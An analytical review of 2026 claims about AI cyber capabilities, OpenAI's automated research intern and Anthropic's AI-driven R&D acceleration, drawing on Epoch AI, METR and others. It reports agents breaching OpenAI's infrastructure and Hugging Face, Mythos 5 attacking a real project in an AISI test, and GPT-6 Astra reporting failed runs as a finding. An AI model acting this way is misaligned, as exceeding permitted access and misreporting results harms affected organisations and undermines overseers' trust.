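Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected other partners' accounts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

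The most prominent doubts came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that billions of people use indirectly. Someone else ran Mythos Preview on curl's code for him, and it found one low-severity vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement had been mainly marketing and that the model was not noticeably better than earlier AI tools.

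Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan led to fixes for 18 more flaws, four of them of medium severity. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned it.

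Something similar happened in August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security start-up AISLE then found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells a competing product, but Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that the company's AI tools and engineers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual.

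Both episodes suggest that a model's success in finding flaws depends heavily on its scaffold and the people using it. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, or that the model can't find flaws in it.

AISLE has also claimed that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. People who replied to *Against Credulous AI Hype* objected that AISLE had chosen which code to show the models and had not reported how often the models raised false alarms. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

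Stenberg had earlier complained that AI reports were wrong, but by autumn he called them typically accurate, though much too wordy (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports at once (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of the flaws as low severity and did not officially say which model it had used. Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to real problems, but Stenberg considered them so trivial that the project might leave the programme if this continued.

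Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been good at it too. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. The curl results fit that judgement, but they don't test the stronger part of Anthropic's claim, which was about exploits.

### A jump or the existing trend

For exploits, Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

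Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI explains that they were often looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not from the stronger version that partners received in April. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated.

Much of the lead came from newer, harder tests. ExploitGym consists of 898 flaws that developers have since repaired. Anthropic says that universities and a research institute built it, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with the standard protections switched on. These tests address the complaint about two Firefox flaws much better than the Firefox test could. The index still isn't fully independent, because the companies ran some of its benchmarks themselves.

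Anthropic also reported a jump in general ability on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It fitted one line to its models' earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compared the slopes. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on its starting point. The high figure comes from starting at Opus 4.6, released two months before the Mythos announcement. The claim of "over eight months of progress in two" comes from multiplying those two months by 4.3, which gives 8.6 months of progress at the earlier pace.

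There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim. A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has only two points, so an error in either score changes the slope. Anthropic acknowledges that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. The result also depends on when Anthropic announced the model. If it had waited until the public release in June, the same gain would have taken four months and the pace would have been about 2.1 times the old one.

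People discussing the claim online also suggested that Mythos Preview was simply larger than Anthropic's Opus models, which would produce a single step up rather than a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back near the old AECI trend, which supports this explanation.

The evidence from other testers doesn't settle whether the pace has changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was too close to the limit of its test suite to help answer the question.

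The ability to write exploits did jump, but the evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much less clear. It is still uncertain whether the general pace of progress changed. For defenders, it matters more that a second company's model got similar results on AISI's range within weeks. Restricting one model could give defenders a head start, but probably only a short one.

### What happened later

The restricted successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better. It completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular that covers complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

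Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been on sale for weeks without a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about hacking ability, because GPT-5.5 was worse than the April version of Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July but caused no harm.

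Neither incident involved Mythos Preview, so neither can confirm what Anthropic said about it in April. But the targets were real, which is some evidence that AI agents can attack more than networks built for practice. The incidents don't show how often such attacks would succeed against organisations that are expecting them. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenders to its tests, which would measure this more directly.

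## OpenAI's automated research intern: a milestone declared reached

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meeting a goal it had set the previous autumn. This claim is harder for outsiders to check than a report of a software flaw, because the system works inside OpenAI on the company's own research. The claim matters for safety because AI that does AI research could help build more capable AI, which would then be better at the research. This loop, which AI companies call recursive self-improvement (RSI), could improve models faster than people can test or control them.

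### The goal and its definition

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI two deadlines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company was to have an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026, and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" and says these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

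Part of this definition was public by March, when Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI therefore did not shorten the tasks at the last minute to suit its results. But Heaven described the planned intern as autonomous, while the September definition has it working under human direction, which is easier to achieve.

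Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Unlike METR's time horizons, the definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nine times out of ten or once in twenty.

### Running time and spending

The best-known figure in the announcement was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August. A workday here is eight hours, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked, which is about the same as running one agent day and night for each person.

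*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this ratio does not mean research has become three times as fast, because it measures how long agents run, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. An agent that spends a whole night failing to fix a bug adds more to the total than one that fixes it in ten minutes.

Use also varied widely between people. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If running time was as uneven as spending, the typical researcher had far fewer than the average of 3.1 agent workdays. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

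On 18 November, OpenAI published newer figures in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that average running time had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher in October and that median spending was $2,400 a day. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, though running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than that.

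The spending is good evidence that OpenAI finds agents useful, since it could have sold that computing power or used it for training, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means the remaining 60% would do at least as much with agents as the whole team would without them, so each person would be at least 1.67 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and programmers have misjudged how AI affects their own speed before.

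A few of the September measurements were closer to research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels. Attendance fell at the sessions several teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Agents had probably taken over much of the troubleshooting, which removes one obstacle to research but leaves many others.

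### How OpenAI estimated success

The success rates are more informative than the running time. OpenAI calculated them from tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents in their normal work, grouped by its estimate of how long a person would need. An AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

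In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in. By October they completed 46%. Over the same period, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

These are real tasks that people wanted done, which is a major advantage over a benchmark. But no human did the same tasks for comparison, so the task lengths are all estimates. The success rate also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were a fifth of all tasks and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

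A bigger problem for the trend is that researchers changed what they delegated. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its Codex agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the people delegating work in October had therefore barely done so a year earlier. They may since have learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them.

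The effect could be large because success depends heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

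Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI named monitoring as one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate within each range and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that its task mix changed. It could separate the effect of that change from improvement in the models by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks, or by giving old tasks to new models.

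### Tasks that take a few days

The rates above stop at eight hours, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. We can roughly extend the rates with METR's formula, in which each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. If we take the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the odds in October fell by 37% per doubling. A few days means at least two working days, or 16 hours.

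| Task length for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 2 working days (extrapolated) | about 5% | about 21% |
| 3 working days (extrapolated) | about 3% | about 17% |

Each of the last two rows depends on only two measured points, and multi-day tasks may not follow the same curve. Still, they suggest that in October an agent working alone would complete about one in five two-day tasks. The rate was probably somewhat lower a month earlier, when OpenAI made its declaration.

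Requiring agents to work alone is stricter than OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, and the 35% counts only unaided successes, then agents were completing over 70% of tasks of that length, with or without help. The real figure may be lower, because agents probably needed less help by then. An intervention might also be anything from a one-word approval to a new plan containing most of the thinking the task required.

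OpenAI's declaration is therefore defensible if "can" means "sometimes" and the human director helps along the way. Human interns need help too, but a research manager who gave the system a two-day task and left it alone should have expected it to fail.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In September, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam set out a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He then used OpenAI's November data to make a more specific argument, comparing the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those in OpenAI's own work and in similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

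Naam took his benchmark figures from estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on charts that badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

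Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The real-world horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The factors of 33 and 41 are based on the benchmark estimate for the same models that the companies' data cover, and imply benchmark horizons of a little over six hours.

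A horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, though it sounds far too short. For October, the curve behind the table above gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes.

Naam also says that the gap is widening, because real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Whether they are depends on the success rate used. On the fitted curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's own estimates. The 80% figures are less certain, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. If they are roughly right, agents are getting much better at hard tasks but still failing a persistent share of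 easy ones.

Naam ends the article with three objections that critics have raised. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting an index into hours is uncertain, especially for models beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months and the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the index would have to be wrong by more than 20 points to explain the whole gap, an error larger than the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

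Using 80% success may be a more serious weakness than the choice of index. Analysts disagree about METR's 80% horizons, and if these are ten times too long, as one analysis argued, the error would account for most of Naam's factor. A comparison at 50% success avoids both this dispute and the index. METR's November figure of a working week, about 40 hours, is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's work. Even if the true figure is two working days, the ratio is about seven.

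The objection about impossible tasks is that some requests in real work can't succeed. The data may be missing, for example, or the idea may simply be wrong. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% overall, however capable it was. The effect can be estimated by fitting the curve only to the tasks that could succeed:

- If 10% of tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16.
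- If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes.
- If half were impossible, it would be about four and a half hours.

Impossible requests could thus explain part of the gap, but even if half of all requests were impossible, the horizon would still be shorter than the roughly six hours that the benchmarks imply. It would help to know how often skilled people fail at the same requests.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so their data understate the best AI. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had released nothing as detailed, and he criticises it for this. Public models offer little support for a large lead. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic could still be ahead in its unreleased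 models or in how well its staff use models.

Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that METR would call three hours long might count as one hour at OpenAI. The same work would then give the agent a shorter horizon. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

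Naam's exact factors are therefore doubtful, but the gap is probably real, because it fits METR's results on messier tasks and the maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which runs the capabilities index, tested the index's best-scoring models on work that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The graders used the same standards as for human work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

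Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

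GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that is especially relevant to an automated research intern. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who read only the write-up might have believed the finding.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

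The test has a selection effect. Before the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will ever pass, no matter how much of the work AI has taken over. The test is also small and covers one organisation. It is good evidence that the best models still make mistakes that a competent employee would not, but weaker evidence of how many jobs they could do.

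### Research with unreliable agents

An agent that usually fails can still speed up research if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose it completes one in five two-day tasks, and a researcher needs an hour to describe each task and check the result. Five attempts take five hours of the researcher's time and save 16. If failures look convincing and each attempt takes the researcher four hours, the five attempts take 20 hours, more than the agent saves. OpenAI's staff complained in interviews about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", and GPT-6 Astra's false finding at Epoch AI shows how time-consuming checking could become.

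Agents must be much more reliable to do research without people. An agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete ten in a row only 11% of the time, unless it can notice its failures and try again. Naam's 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to a fully automated researcher, the goal for March 2028, than to an intern whose work someone checks.

People at OpenAI still supplied most of the direction in 2026. Up to August, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote for researchers. Interviewees said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights were for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

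Agents can also cause harm before they are reliable researchers. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service where training ran, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. Restricting one model may therefore slow a company's research much less than it slows work on that model.

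OpenAI wrote in the September report that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

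## Anthropic's research speed-up: an independent review with redactions

OpenAI measured its own progress towards automated research and published the results. Anthropic publishes similar figures, but in August 2026 it also let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff.

In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February but 26% in August. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own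 work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for how fast AI models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. AI automating research must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

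The share of work that Claude does is a poor measure of speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding up the rest, if staff would otherwise have skipped that quarter. The 26% also comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The two code figures are hard to reconcile. If people wrote the remaining 10%, each engineer would be writing four or five times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is unlikely. Claude's share is probably well above 90%, or Anthropic counts code differently for the two figures.

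### Why more code doesn't mean equally more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much extra research that much code could represent.

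Research also requires thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other work holds researchers back. Kwa's basic formula is:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the researcher's overall speed-up. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tried other assumptions and found that they barely changed the overall speed-up. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to produce an eightfold rise. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough. The overall speed-up is about 2.75 in the first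 case and 2.9 in the second. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's more detailed model gives a speed-up of between 1.8 and 2.1. Staff may also write code that nobody needed. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it should be and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the basic formula gives a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa's best guess is still about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

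If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, the company's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With computing unchanged, a 2.8-fold speed-up of labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast.

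By the third quarter, the amount of code had risen more than 45-fold, and Kwa's method no longer gives a stable answer. Kwa points out that its stability for an eightfold rise was a mathematical coincidence. For a 45-fold rise, the same formulas give a speed-up of 3.7 if code is a poor substitute for other work and 12.2 if it is a good one. The lower figure would also require AI to have made each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that much of the new code adds little to research.

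### Surveys and experiments

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold speed-up would mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. The article calls this very unlikely.

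In its February risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The 12-fold figure from October is even weaker evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack.

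METR has reason to distrust such answers. In its early 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. The interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, barely excluding zero. METR (2025) considered the evidence that developers overestimated AI's help to be stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

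METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

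METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from 30 November, describes a pilot that avoids much of this problem. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a finished model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

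That is a large difference between models released four months apart, but the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the script after every change. On a similar Anthropic test, speeding up the training of a small model, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI could help much less with research where progress can't be measured so easily.

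### How a capabilities index works

Surveys and experiments measure how AI affects people's work, but the threshold concerns the progress of the models, for which Anthropic uses a capabilities index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI collects many models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and a that best fit those scores. No model has scores on every benchmark, but there is enough overlap to put a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale. Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

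On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50% and one with 155 scores 73%. But a model with 170 scores 98.2% and one with 175 scores 99.3%, so five more points of ability barely change the result. An index therefore needs benchmarks hard enough for the newest models, and Anthropic had few such benchmarks for Mythos Preview.

AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, includes internal results and unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page on the method, notes that few tests and models link the internal data to the public data, and that the index is backward-looking. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help the model gives with research shows up only in later models' scores.

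### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

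METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. That range is a judgement, not a statistical interval. Not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is AECI. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which determines how much a point on the scale is worth. Its estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

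The result also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, around the beginning of the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so the new doubling comes on top of that acceleration. However, Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace, which is a stricter test than comparing it with an average that includes a slow stretch.

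METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

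If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Whether that meets the threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on how Anthropic reads the policy, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That view is reasonable given METR's estimate, but if the true figure is 1.3 or 1.4, Anthropic is well below the threshold.

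At this stage, AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### What Anthropic redacted

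On 5 November METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered to them.

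The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Some of it concerns what caused the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. Readers can see the scores behind the AECI trend and question it, but they have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

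Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but thought the missing details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their own research. Speeding up every competitor's AI research is a real safety concern. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed text would have helped anyone.

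In one case, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Benzinga (2026) reported that in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

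METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have informed readers much better than "not yet two".

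METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence that the arrangement did not silence it.

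### Other lines through the same scores

The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at the same pace as before. That would be much less worrying than a steeper trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information suggesting that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, which would fit a single jump.

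*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump as the whole explanation. Adding the most recent of these models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. But METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

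dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. The scores also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

| Data and method | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (METR's main analysis) | 1.9 times |
| The same index before the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 times |
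| Other assumptions about task difficulty (METR) | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| Jump, with the steeper trend starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 times |

METR's finding on computing power seems to be evidence against a jump caused by a larger model. But dprkay wonders whether METR ruled out computing power only as a cause of the steeper trend, and not as a cause of a one-off jump. The redactions make this hard to settle.

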